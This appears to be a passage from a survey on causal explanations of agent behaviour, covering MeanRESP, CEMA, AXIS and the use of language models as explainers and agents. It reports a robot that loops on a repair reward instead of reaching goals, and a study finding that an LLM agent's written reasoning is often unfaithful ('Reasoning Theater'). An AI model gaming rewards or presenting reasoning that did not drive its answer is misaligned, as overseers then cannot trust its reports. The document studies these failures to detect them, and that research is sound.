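For some agents, nobody has to make that assumption, because the agent calculates the value of each action before it acts. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, present MeanRESP, which builds an SCM of this calculation. It applies mainly to agents that plan with a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of repeated decisions with uncertain results. An MDP is a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, d, γ⟩:

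- **S** is the set of states. Each state can combine several facts, or state factors, such as a robot's position and how long it has until it breaks down.
- **A** is the set of actions.
- **T(s, a, s′)** is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- **R(s, a, s′)** is the reward for that step.
- **d(s)** is the probability of starting in state s.
- **γ** is the discount factor, at least 0 and less than 1, which determines how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones.

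The word "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. To solve an MDP, a planner finds the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward it can expect from there if it always acts as well as possible:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], summed over all next states s′

The best policy takes, in each state, the action that achieves this maximum.

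Nashed and colleagues use two SCMs. The first contains the state factors and a finished policy, and they use it to predict what the agent would do in a different state. The variables in the second are the rewards, the transition probabilities and the values of states, which are connected by the equation above. They use this SCM to predict what the agent would do in the same state if it had planned for a different world.

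In the second SCM, the arrows run from later states to earlier ones because the planner calculates the value of an earlier state from the values of later ones. A future reward can therefore be part of a faithful explanation for an MDP agent, unlike for Mario's script, because the planner used its figure for that reward to choose the action.

### Scoring responsibility

MeanRESP looks for causes using the Halpern-Pearl definition, in which a cause must make a difference to the event under some setting of other variables. It then scores each cause. The basic idea, from Chockler and Halpern, is that a cause has less responsibility if more of the other variables have to change before it makes a difference. If W is the set of variables that must change,

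responsibility = 1 / (1 + |W|)

where |W| is the number of variables in W. The two forests with two dropped matches show why this is useful. If both matches are needed to start the fire, each makes a difference without any other change, so each has a responsibility of 1. If either match is enough, each makes a difference only once the other is removed, so each has a responsibility of ½. Counterfactual Shapley values were ½ in both forests.

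MeanRESP refines the score by averaging. For a given number |W| of changed variables, it tries every way of changing them and every alternative value of the suspected cause. It counts how often the event would change, then divides that count by the number of attempts and by 1 + |W|. For yes-or-no variables, each match scores ½ if the forest fire needs both matches and ⅛ if it needs only one. A cause therefore gets a high score if many alternatives would have changed the decision, and a low score if only a rare combination would have.

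The score has no sign, unlike a coefficient in T-SCE, so it shows that a variable mattered to the choice but not whether a higher value would have favoured that choice. However, it can also apply to a set of variables that matter only in combination, and T-SCE has no equivalent measure for such sets.

### One action, four explanations

Nashed and colleagues demonstrate the method on a robot that crosses a grid with four possible goals. At one square it goes left, which leads to goal 1 with 40% probability and goal 2 with 60%. Going right almost always leads to goal 3. Goals 1 to 4 are worth 80, −50, −40 and 100 points, respectively.

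| What MeanRESP varies | Causes of going left |
|---|---|
| State factors | The robot's location; the fact that this is not a repair point |
| Rewards | The value of goal 3 (0.55); the value of goal 1 (0.30) |
| Transitions | The probabilities of where left and right lead |
| Future states | The states that lead to goal 1 |

(In the state-factor example, repairs earn a small reward instead of costing a point.)

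The results for rewards may look odd, since goal 4 has the highest value and the robot is more likely to reach goal 2 than goal 1. Rough arithmetic, leaving out discounting and the cost of each step, shows why they make sense:

value of left = 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × (−50) = 2

value of right = 0.99 × (−40) + 0.01 × 100 = −38.6

Nashed and colleagues let each reward vary between −100 and 100. Right becomes the better choice if goal 3 is worth more than about 1 point or goal 1 is worth less than about −21.5. Both are possible within that range, but goal 3 has more values that would change the decision, which is consistent with its higher score. Goal 2 would have to be worth less than about −118, or goal 4 more than 4,000, so neither can change the decision alone.

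The arithmetic also fits the other explanations. MeanRESP identifies goal 1 as the most influential future, even though goal 2 is more likely, because goal 1 adds 32 points to the value of going left. In a variant where the two goals are worth the same, it no longer matters which one the robot reaches, and MeanRESP correctly drops the left-hand probabilities from the causes.

Another variant shows how such an explanation can reveal a mistake in an agent's design. If a repair earns two points, the value of goal 1 is no longer a cause of going left. The robot now goes left to reach a repair point, where it can collect the reward repeatedly without ever finishing. The designer presumably wanted the robot to reach goals, so the absence of goal 1's value from the causes suggests a design mistake.

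All four explanations are about why the robot chose to go left. They can't explain why it then ended up on the path to goal 2 instead of goal 1, because that is a matter of chance in the model. Nashed and colleagues stress that their framework explains choices rather than outcomes, whereas T-SCE explains both.

### Exact and approximate answers

An exact answer requires a search through sets of variables, and the bounds on its running time are enormous. For the general algorithm that works through the planner's graph layer by layer, the bound includes the term

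2^(7|S||A|/2)

For an MDP with only 10 states and 4 actions, this is 2¹⁴⁰, or about 10⁴². Nashed and colleagues say their bounds look completely intractable but are very loose in practice. Most states lead to only a few others, and the program can skip variables that have no path to the action.

The exact method can answer questions about state factors in any MDP with a finite number of states. For questions about rewards and transitions, it requires a fixed number of steps, because the values of states in an endless process depend on each other circularly. For endless problems, the program stops the calculation after a chosen number of steps and removes the arrows that would create a cycle, so the result is approximate. It also has to replace continuous quantities, such as probabilities, with a limited set of values.

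Some shortcuts don't reduce accuracy. If a robot's wheels slip with the same probability everywhere, the program can vary that one probability instead of every entry in the transition table. This also excludes worlds that make no sense, such as one where the floor is slippery in only one square, and only when the robot goes left.

When even this is too slow, Monte Carlo MeanRESP draws random samples of the suspected causes, the other variables to change and their values. The number of steps is then at most of the order of

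κ × η × υ × β × (2^β + χ)

Here κ, η, υ and χ are the numbers of samples of each kind, and β is the largest number of other variables that may change at once. The user chooses all five. The calculation is now exponential only in β, not in the size of the MDP. The exponential term is 8 when β is 3 and about a million when β is 20.

Sampling can miss a cause but cannot produce a false one, because a score rises above zero only when the program finds a combination that meets the definition. If the true score is ρ, the probability of missing the cause after n samples is at most (1 − ρ)ⁿ. With 100 samples, this bound is 0.6% for a score of 0.05 and 37% for a score of 0.01. Sampling is most likely to miss the causes with the least responsibility, which an explanation would probably leave out anyway.

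The ranking of the causes is less reliable than their scores. Nashed and colleagues compared sampled and exact scores for 60 states of a simulated moon lander, using up to 5,000 samples. The sampled scores quickly came close to the exact ones, but the ranking took longer to settle, probably because several causes had nearly equal scores. An explanation that includes only the top two or three causes could therefore change from one run to the next even when the scores barely change.

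### Which explanations people prefer

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2023), an earlier short paper on the same framework, reports a user study of the framework's explanations. The 189 participants saw simulated driving scenes in which a car followed an MDP policy. They ranked seven explanations of each action, four from the causal framework and three from older methods that use rules of thumb. All seven took the form "The car [action] because [one or more reasons]", so they differed only in the choice of reasons.

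The participants' order of preference was:

1. causal explanations by state factors, and causal explanations by future states (no significant difference);
2. an older method that also uses state factors;
3. causal explanations by rewards, and causal explanations by transitions (no significant difference);
4. an older method that uses rewards;
5. an older method that uses transitions.

Within each type of explanation, participants preferred the causal version. But they preferred the older method's state factors to the causal framework's rewards and transitions, so the type of explanation mattered at least as much as the method that produced it. People apparently would rather hear about the traffic, or about what is going to happen, than about the planner's figures.

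That is a problem if the fault lies in the figures. For the designer of the robot that collects repair rewards forever, the most useful explanation is the kind these participants ranked lower. A passenger and an engineer may need different explanations of the same action, and MeanRESP can supply either. In the 2025 paper, Nashed and colleagues also found a strong preference for their system's explanations over those of other systems. Neither result measures whether the explanations helped anyone predict or correct the agent.

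### Simulating other agents

A self-driving car's decisions depend on the cars around it, which change from minute to minute, so a fixed causal graph with a node for each car would soon be out of date. CEMA, which Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues presented in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), instead requires a probabilistic simulator that can continue a scene in many different ways. It simulates alternative futures for all the agents in the scene and ranks possible causes by how well they correlate with the decision across the simulations.

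As an example with invented numbers, suppose a car changes lane and a passenger asks why. The program runs 200 simulations starting shortly before the decision. In 100 of them the vehicle ahead brakes, and the car changes lane in 80 of these. In the other 100 the vehicle ahead doesn't brake, and the car changes lane in 10. The correlation between the braking and the lane change is about 0.70. A motorcycle is present in half of the 200 simulations, and the car changes lane in 50 of the 100 with the motorcycle and 40 of the 100 without it. The correlation between the motorcycle's presence and the lane change is only about 0.10, so the explanation would mention the braking first.

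Correlation is better evidence here than in ordinary recordings, because the program creates the variation itself. But it can still mislead when agents respond to each other. If the vehicle ahead brakes, the car behind may slow down too, and its slowing would then correlate with the lane change without having caused it. A simulator makes it possible to check this by forcing the car behind to keep its speed and rerunning the scene.

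Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues tested CEMA in simulated driving scenarios and report that it found the correct causes even with many other vehicles present. In a user study, participants rated its explanations as highly as good explanations written by people. The explanations also increased participants' trust in self-driving cars, which is desirable only if the cars are reliable. Action influence models had no significant effect on trust, but the two studies used different agents and tasks.

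### Comparison with explanation trees

The methods differ from T-SCE's explanation trees, and from each other, in what they need and what they can explain.

| Method | What must be known beforehand | Is the policy modelled? | Reach in time | Are alternatives computed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation tree | A signed graph for each context | Only as arrows among others | Back or forward, to a chosen depth | No |
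| Action influence model | A hand-made graph | No | Forward to the rewards | For "why not" questions |
| Distal explanation | A hand-made graph; recordings | By a decision tree that imitates it | Forward to a later action and the rewards | Yes, in the imitation |
| Causal world model | The state variables and rewards; recordings; the policy | It chooses later actions in the simulation | Forward, for a chosen number of steps | Yes, for other actions |
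| MeanRESP | The MDP, or the policy alone for state factors | Yes | The present state, and forward as far as the agent plans | Yes |
| CEMA | A simulator of all the agents | It runs inside the simulation | Forward from a chosen moment | Yes |

The explanation tree needs the least knowledge. Someone with only a recording and a rough idea of the signs can build one. MeanRESP needs access to the agent's model or policy, which developers usually have but outside investigators often don't. That access makes it possible to test a reason, such as Mario's earlier target, instead of inferring it from a graph.

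The explanation tree is also the only one of the six that traces a situation back through its earlier causes. MeanRESP gives the robot's location as a reason for going left but doesn't explain how the robot came to be there. Explaining the choice itself doesn't require that history, because an MDP policy depends only on the current state. The history does matter for the choice if the agent has a memory, or if the recorded variables leave out part of what it observes. It also matters if someone wants to know how to prevent the situation from arising again, or who was responsible for it.

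The accuracy of a computed alternative depends on the model that computes it. Learned equations are most accurate for situations the agent has often been in, but counterfactual questions are usually about situations it avoided. For example, a model learned from the agent that rarely built workers would wrongly predict that building more of them would have earned no extra money. A hand-built simulator doesn't depend on the agent's experience in this way, but it has to model the other agents' behaviour correctly.

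The two approaches could also be combined. If an explanation tree gives four reasons for an action, a simulator can try four specific changes, which takes far fewer runs than searching every set of variables. The tree would supply the history, and the reruns would rule out reasons that made no difference. The reruns would not find a cause missing from the graph. Where either of two causes is enough on its own, as with the two arsonists, the simulator would have to change both together.

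## Can a language model explain an agent's behaviour causally?

A language model is a neural network that generates text. A user can give it a recording of a game, ask why Mario ran at the Goomba, and get a fluent answer without supplying a causal graph. Whether that answer is a causal explanation depends on whether the model invented the reasons or put into words what a causal method computed. A language model may also be the agent whose behaviour needs explaining, since developers now use these models to browse the web, control robots and play games.

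### Inventing the explanation

In *Causal Articulation Theory*, Zečević, Dhami and Kersting argue that a meaningful explanation should reflect how the data came about. They write that language models "routinely produce fluent explanations that amount to unfaithful rationalizations" of that process. A rationalisation is a plausible reason that played no part in producing the behaviour, like the nine points in Mario's case.

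The proposed alternative is to derive the sentence from the structure and coefficients of the structural causal model (SCM), as SCE and T-SCE do. In the theory, the explanation rules become "articulation rules". It starts with static linear models and then relaxes some assumptions to cover time and action. None of the experiments listed in the paper's abstract tests a language model, so the claim that language models rationalise needs other evidence.

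*Causal Parrots* (2023) gives three reasons for thinking that language models are not causal. The models learn from text rather than physical measurements. They contain no explicit causal assumptions, such as structural equations. And the Causal Hierarchy Theorem shows that observational data alone cannot settle causal questions for any model, much as the clinic's records could not show which treatment was better.

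The third reason is weaker than it looks, because text often includes the results of interventions. An article about a randomised trial describes what happened when researchers assigned the treatment, and a language model trained on it can repeat the result without inferring it. *Causal Parrots* allows for this, conjecturing that when language models answer causal questions correctly, they are repeating causal facts stated in their training text.

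A language model may be able to explain how altitude affects temperature just by repeating facts. It would be unlikely to say that the Matterhorn is high because it is cold, as SCE did when using one learned graph. An individual agent's behaviour is harder to explain, because nobody has written down why that program acted as it did at that moment. With only the recording and the rules of the game, a language model, like a person, would have to guess at Mario's script, and the nine points are the natural guess. A model that had the script could probably find the right answer in the code.

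*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) takes a similar position on human decisions, arguing that predicting a choice and writing a plausible rationale for it are both different from explaining it.

### Questioning a simulator

A language model can also get the missing information by experiment. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, connect one to a driving simulator. Like CEMA, their method, called AXIS, requires a simulator that includes the policies of all the vehicles. In AXIS, though, the language model chooses which changes to simulate:

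1. A program turns the recording into text and adds the user's question. The text includes named manoeuvres such as "change lane left", because language models handle long lists of steering and acceleration values badly.
2. The language model outputs a query. It can add a vehicle, remove one, ask what would happen if a vehicle did something else from a given time, or ask what a vehicle was doing at a given time.
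3. The simulator runs the query, and the program turns the result into text, including the rewards of the vehicle in question.
4. The language model writes a provisional explanation based on everything so far.
5. The loop returns to step 2 until the model outputs "DONE" or reaches ten rounds. The model then writes the final explanation.

The design follows the counterfactual effect size model, a psychological theory that people pick something as the cause of an event if it correlates with the event across many similar situations they imagine. When a drunk driver hits a tree, people blame the drinking more than the tree, because a drunk driver would crash in most similar situations and a sober one would not.

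In the paper's main example, a user asks why vehicle 0 moved into the left lane. The language model makes four queries.

| Query | Result from the simulator | The model's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| What was vehicle 1 doing at step 40? | Changing lane to the right | It was merging into vehicle 0's lane |
| Remove vehicle 1 | Vehicle 0 stays in its lane | The lane change was a response to vehicle 1 |
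| What if vehicle 0 had stayed in its lane? | Both vehicles continue in the same lane | Staying would have been less safe and less efficient |
| What was vehicle 2 doing at step 60? | Yielding | Vehicle 2 had no influence |

The final explanation is that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1 had blocked its path and slowed it down. Removing vehicle 1 tests this directly, just as changing the facts one at a time tested the reasons for Mario's target. The simulated vehicles also choose their routes with search algorithms, so an explanation that refers to speed or safety can be faithful here.

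The last conclusion in the table is not justified. Observing that vehicle 2 was yielding doesn't show whether it influenced vehicle 0, and the yielding might even be why the left lane was free. The model could have removed vehicle 2 and rerun the scene, but it drew a causal conclusion from the observation instead. AXIS lets the language model test a reason but does not force it to do so.

### What the driving tests found

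Gyevnár and colleagues used ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles and up to three questions per scenario. Every vehicle drove sensibly in five scenarios, another vehicle behaved irrationally in two, and a vehicle was hidden from view in three. They tested AXIS with five language models from 2024 or 2025 and compared it with the same models explaining the recording without a simulator. Models with up to seven billion parameters were too weak to test because they only copied text from the prompt.

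The judge was another language model, Claude 3.5. It rated how well each explanation matched one written by the researchers, and how complete, satisfying, detailed and trustworthy it seemed. It also used the explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and next action. In the table, the first figure is for the model alone and the second for AXIS. (The results call the fourth model o4-mini, while the description of the experiment has o1.)

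| Model | Correctness, out of 5 | Preference, out of 5 | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 2.81 → 2.36 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 3.19 → 3.15 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

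With no explanation, the judge correctly predicted 56% of the goals and 53% of the next actions. With explanations that the models wrote without a simulator, it averaged 52% and 53%, so those explanations didn't help. With AXIS, it averaged 66% and 57%. The lack of improvement without a simulator is better evidence against invented explanations than anything in the abstract of *Causal Articulation Theory*, although the judge was not a person.

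These gains are less certain than they look. The accuracies are all fractions of 22, which suggests 22 questions per model, so GPT-4.1's rise from 59% to 73% comes from three more correct predictions. AXIS also had an advantage in the scoring. It produces an explanation in every round, and the researchers reported the round the judge rated highest for preference and correctness. The best of several attempts will usually beat a single attempt, even if the simulator adds nothing. A fairer test would give the model without a simulator the same number of attempts and count its best one too.

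The preference scores are particularly hard to interpret. Gyevnár and colleagues found that the judge often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, details that people might consider unnecessary. They list a study with human participants as future work.

AXIS performed worst in the scenarios where its simulator could have helped most. When another driver behaved irrationally, the language models mostly ignored the irrationality and never proposed a simulation in which a vehicle was forced to act irrationally. In the scenarios with hidden vehicles, the prompt mentioned that some might be present. The models still missed them, and so never queried the simulator about them, or assumed that every other vehicle was hidden. In one of these scenarios, a car stops because a vehicle on the priority road has stopped for no visible reason, which suggests that something is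 behind a building.

Other researchers give the language model a narrower role. Aryan and Liu's *Causal Reflection with Language Models* describes a system that builds a causal model from states, actions, times and disturbances, and revises it when the model's predictions fail. The language model serves as a "structured interpreter" of this causal model instead of doing the causal reasoning itself.

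### The language model as the agent

A language-model agent fits the two equations of the feedback loop. In the version that Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, set out, the state consists of the current prompt and the network's parameters. The action is the text that the network outputs, and the unmodelled influence is the randomness in its choice of tokens. The environment then responds, which changes the prompt for the next step. (A setting called the temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the network always outputs the token it scores highest.)

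Such an agent often writes out its reasoning before it answers or acts. This looks like a ready-made explanation, but the agent may have reached its answer in some other way. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, tests this with an SCM that has a variable for each reasoning step. With q for the question, sᵢ for the steps, a for the answer and εᵢ for the randomness, the equations are in essence

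sᵢ ← f(q, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, εᵢ)

a ← g(q, s₁, …, sₙ)

The question can affect the answer directly, so the answer need not depend on the reasoning at all. To test whether it does, Khanzadeh replaced the first reasoning step with a statement that contradicts it and let the agent continue from there. The agent used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. A second language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated the similarity between the new and old answers from 0 to 1. The faithfulness score is 1 minus this similarity. A test counted as a violation if the change to the step was substantial but the answers were still nearly the same.

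| Subject | Mean faithfulness | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

In one case, the agent had to start from the premise that humans do not cause climate change, yet it gave practically the same answer as before. Khanzadeh concludes that the written reasoning in such cases is "Reasoning Theater" and that the answer comes from information already stored in the network.

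The figures are inconsistent. The paper describes 500 questions but bases its overall violation rate, 0.767, on 30 audits. The rates in the table cannot come from those 30 audits, because a rate of 96% requires at least 23 and a rate of 92% requires at least another 12, which makes at least 35.

Another problem is that the agent may have corrected its reasoning and then followed it to the answer, rather than ignored it. The agent wrote new steps after the altered one, and Khanzadeh reports that it often noticed the contradiction in those steps and went back to its usual view. To separate the two possibilities, the experimenter would have to contradict the later steps as well, or keep the whole altered text fixed and ask only for the answer. Khanzadeh proposes changing several steps at once in future work.

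The result does show that the first step made little difference to most answers outside mathematics. But a factor can fail the but-for test because something else was enough to produce the same outcome, as with the two arsonists. A changed answer would show that the answer depends on the written steps, but the reasoning could still be unfaithful if the agent left out another influence, such as a hint in the question.

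### Comparing what actions mean

Pona and colleagues ask what an agent would have done in a different situation, given what it did in this one. In their example, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear in the woods. It can face the bear (1), hide (2) or run away (3), and it outputs "2". They ask what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion and options 1 and 3 are cautious.

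Earlier methods answer this token by token. They write the choice of token as

token ← the v with the largest λᵥ + Uᵥ

where λᵥ is the network's score for token v and Uᵥ is a random number drawn from a Gumbel distribution, which makes the tokens come up with the right probabilities. If the agent output "2", the random number for "2" was probably high. Reusing the same random numbers in the jungle therefore makes "2" more likely there, and the agent that hid from a bear now faces a lion.

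Pona and colleagues' method of abstract counterfactuals adds a variable Y for what the action means, here whether it is cautious or courageous. It infers the randomness behind Y from the observed situation, uses this to predict Y in the new situation, and then finds actions that fit. As a made-up example, suppose options 1 and 3 in the jungle are cautious and option 2 is courageous, and the network on its own would choose options 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%. Because the network hid in the observed situation, the method predicts caution with a probability of 90%. It divides this between options 1 and 3 in their original proportions, giving them 54% and 36%. Option 2 gets the remaining 10%.

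In the text-adventure experiment, fixed labels determine what each action means, so Y has no randomness of its own to infer. Under the printed formulas, seeing the agent's first choice would then change nothing. But the published example does show a change, so the researchers presumably let Y vary randomly with the situation instead of deriving it from the action.

They compared the two methods on text written by small language models. In the first test, they altered GPT-2 XL's internal values so that it wrote biographies of women instead of men, and Y was the person's profession. In the second, they changed the last token of a prompt, and Y was the emotion in the continuation. The table shows how often the most probable value of Y differed from the original.

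| Test | Model | Abstract method | Token method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession in 250 biographies | GPT-2 XL | 4% | 40% |
| Emotion in comments | GPT-2 XL | 2% | 32% |
| Emotion in comments | Llama 3.2 1B | 5% | 37% |

Here a person had chosen the categories for Y. When a language model found the categories itself, the abstract method's figures rose to between 12% and 41%, still below the token method's 38% to 67%.

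This measure favours the abstract method, which is designed to preserve Y, but it doesn't establish which counterfactual is correct. If the network gives women different professions from men, an auditor would want to see that change, whereas Pona and colleagues treat it as a side effect to avoid. They prove that the counterfactuals average out to the network's ordinary behaviour in the new situation, so the method can hide such a bias from someone who looks at individual cases, but not from someone who looks at the whole distribution.

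### Is there anything to infer?

The token method treats the language model as a deterministic system with hidden random numbers. Beckers (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, arguing that this treatment rests on an ambiguous idea of what a language model is.

One could describe the system literally, including the deterministic procedure that computers use to produce random-looking numbers. That procedure might start from the time of day, so the answer to "What would the output have been with a different prompt?" could depend on whether the question was about Tuesday or Wednesday, an irrelevant detail. One could instead describe the system as its designers intend it, with each token drawn purely at random from the network's probabilities. The token method follows neither description, because it includes details of the sampling procedure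 in the causal model yet assumes that researchers can swap in a different procedure and still have the same language model.

The choice matters because very different hidden mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a language model answers "yes" 30% of the time to one prompt and 60% of the time to another. If it has just answered "yes" to the first, whether it would have answered "yes" to the second depends on the mechanism.

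| Hidden mechanism | How often | Answer to prompt 1 | Answer to prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | yes | no |
| | 60% | no | yes |
| | 10% | no | no |
| B | 30% | yes | yes |
| | 30% | no | yes |
| | 40% | no | no |

Both mechanisms match the observed rates, and nothing in the model's behaviour can distinguish them. Yet the answer to the second prompt would certainly have been "no" under A and "yes" under B.

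Beckers solves this by using the intended description and putting the probabilities directly into the causal model. Running the language model again on the new prompt then gives the counterfactual answer, which is "yes" 60% of the time. The proof relies on every token depending on the whole prompt. Changing the prompt changes the causes of every token, so the first run carries no information about the tokens in the second. The method also works for commercial models whose internal details are secret.

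The token method instead favours outputs close to the original one. In an extreme case, a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000 with equal probability whatever the prompt, and happens to output 1. Counterfactual stability, the property that the token method is designed to have, implies that the model would certainly have output 1 for a different prompt too. Beckers accepts that this closeness is useful for some purposes, such as comparing language models with fewer samples. But it hinders explanation, where the aim is to find a small change to the prompt that makes a large difference to the output.

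The objection also seems to apply to abstract counterfactuals, at least when only the prompt changes. If we know the network and its prompt completely, the fact that it hid from the bear adds nothing about the lion, because the network has no lasting temperament outside its parameters and prompt. It would add something if we did not know which network we were watching. (Beckers leaves changes to the parameters, as in the biographies, for future work.)

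Explaining the behaviour of an agent in an environment also requires more than one rerun. Beckers points out that the proof does not apply to Markov decision processes, where the next state depends only on the current one. In these processes, a changed history can lead back to a state that actually occurred, and what happened there may be relevant again.

An auditor can check a language model's explanations of itself directly by asking what it would have output if the prompt had been different, rerunning it with that prompt, and comparing the result with its answer. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar did this in a 2025 study that Beckers cites, and concluded that language models still do rather poorly.

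### Fixed templates and free wording

Once a causal method has found the reasons for an agent's behaviour, a template or a language model can put them into a sentence. A template such as T-SCE's always gives the same words for the same codes, so someone can check all eight cases by hand. If a rule is wrong, as in the first printed version of SCE's rules, correcting it fixes every future sentence. A language model can drop a reason, add one, or turn "although" into "because", and it can do so in only one sentence out of a hundred.

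The template does not account for what the listener wants to know. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) study how people infer the unstated contrast in a why-question, such as what the asker expected to happen instead. A language model could infer from the conversation that a doctor asking about Hans's mobility means "worse than last year", a comparison that T-SCE cannot make. The model would then need a new calculation, because the reasons Hans is below average are not necessarily the reasons he has declined. If it only rewords the old result to fit the doctor's question, the explanation will sound more relevant but may be false.

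A language model's fluent prose can also hide errors that would be obvious in SCE's absurd sentences. Asked to express "the mountain is high because it is cold", the model might reverse it, since its training text contains the correct version. The reader would then see a true sentence and not learn that the graph was wrong. Smaller improvements carry a similar risk. Rödling and colleagues generated the clause "because the player did not collide with the enemy". Rewriting this as "because he was still chasing the Goomba" makes it much better English, but "chasing" implies an aim that the graph does not contain.

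Free wording therefore needs checking every time, whereas a template needs it only once, along with each graph it uses. A program could check free wording by extracting each stated cause and its direction from the text and comparing them with the explanation tree. If a simulator is available, the program could also require a rerun for every causal claim, which would have caught the unsupported conclusion about vehicle 2. The extraction can also make mistakes, particularly with implied causes like Mario's aim.

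Researchers can measure how often such mistakes occur by using systems whose causes they know. *LIBERTy* (2026) does this for explanations of language models' predictions. It starts from a fully specified SCM in which concepts determine a text, and a model then makes a prediction from the text. Changing one concept and regenerating the text shows how much that concept affected the prediction. An explanation of a single prediction has to match this effect, while a general explanation has to match the average effect. A similar test for agents could use scripted players like the Killer. Researchers would give a language model the explanation tree, extract the reasons from what it writes, and count how many are in the script.
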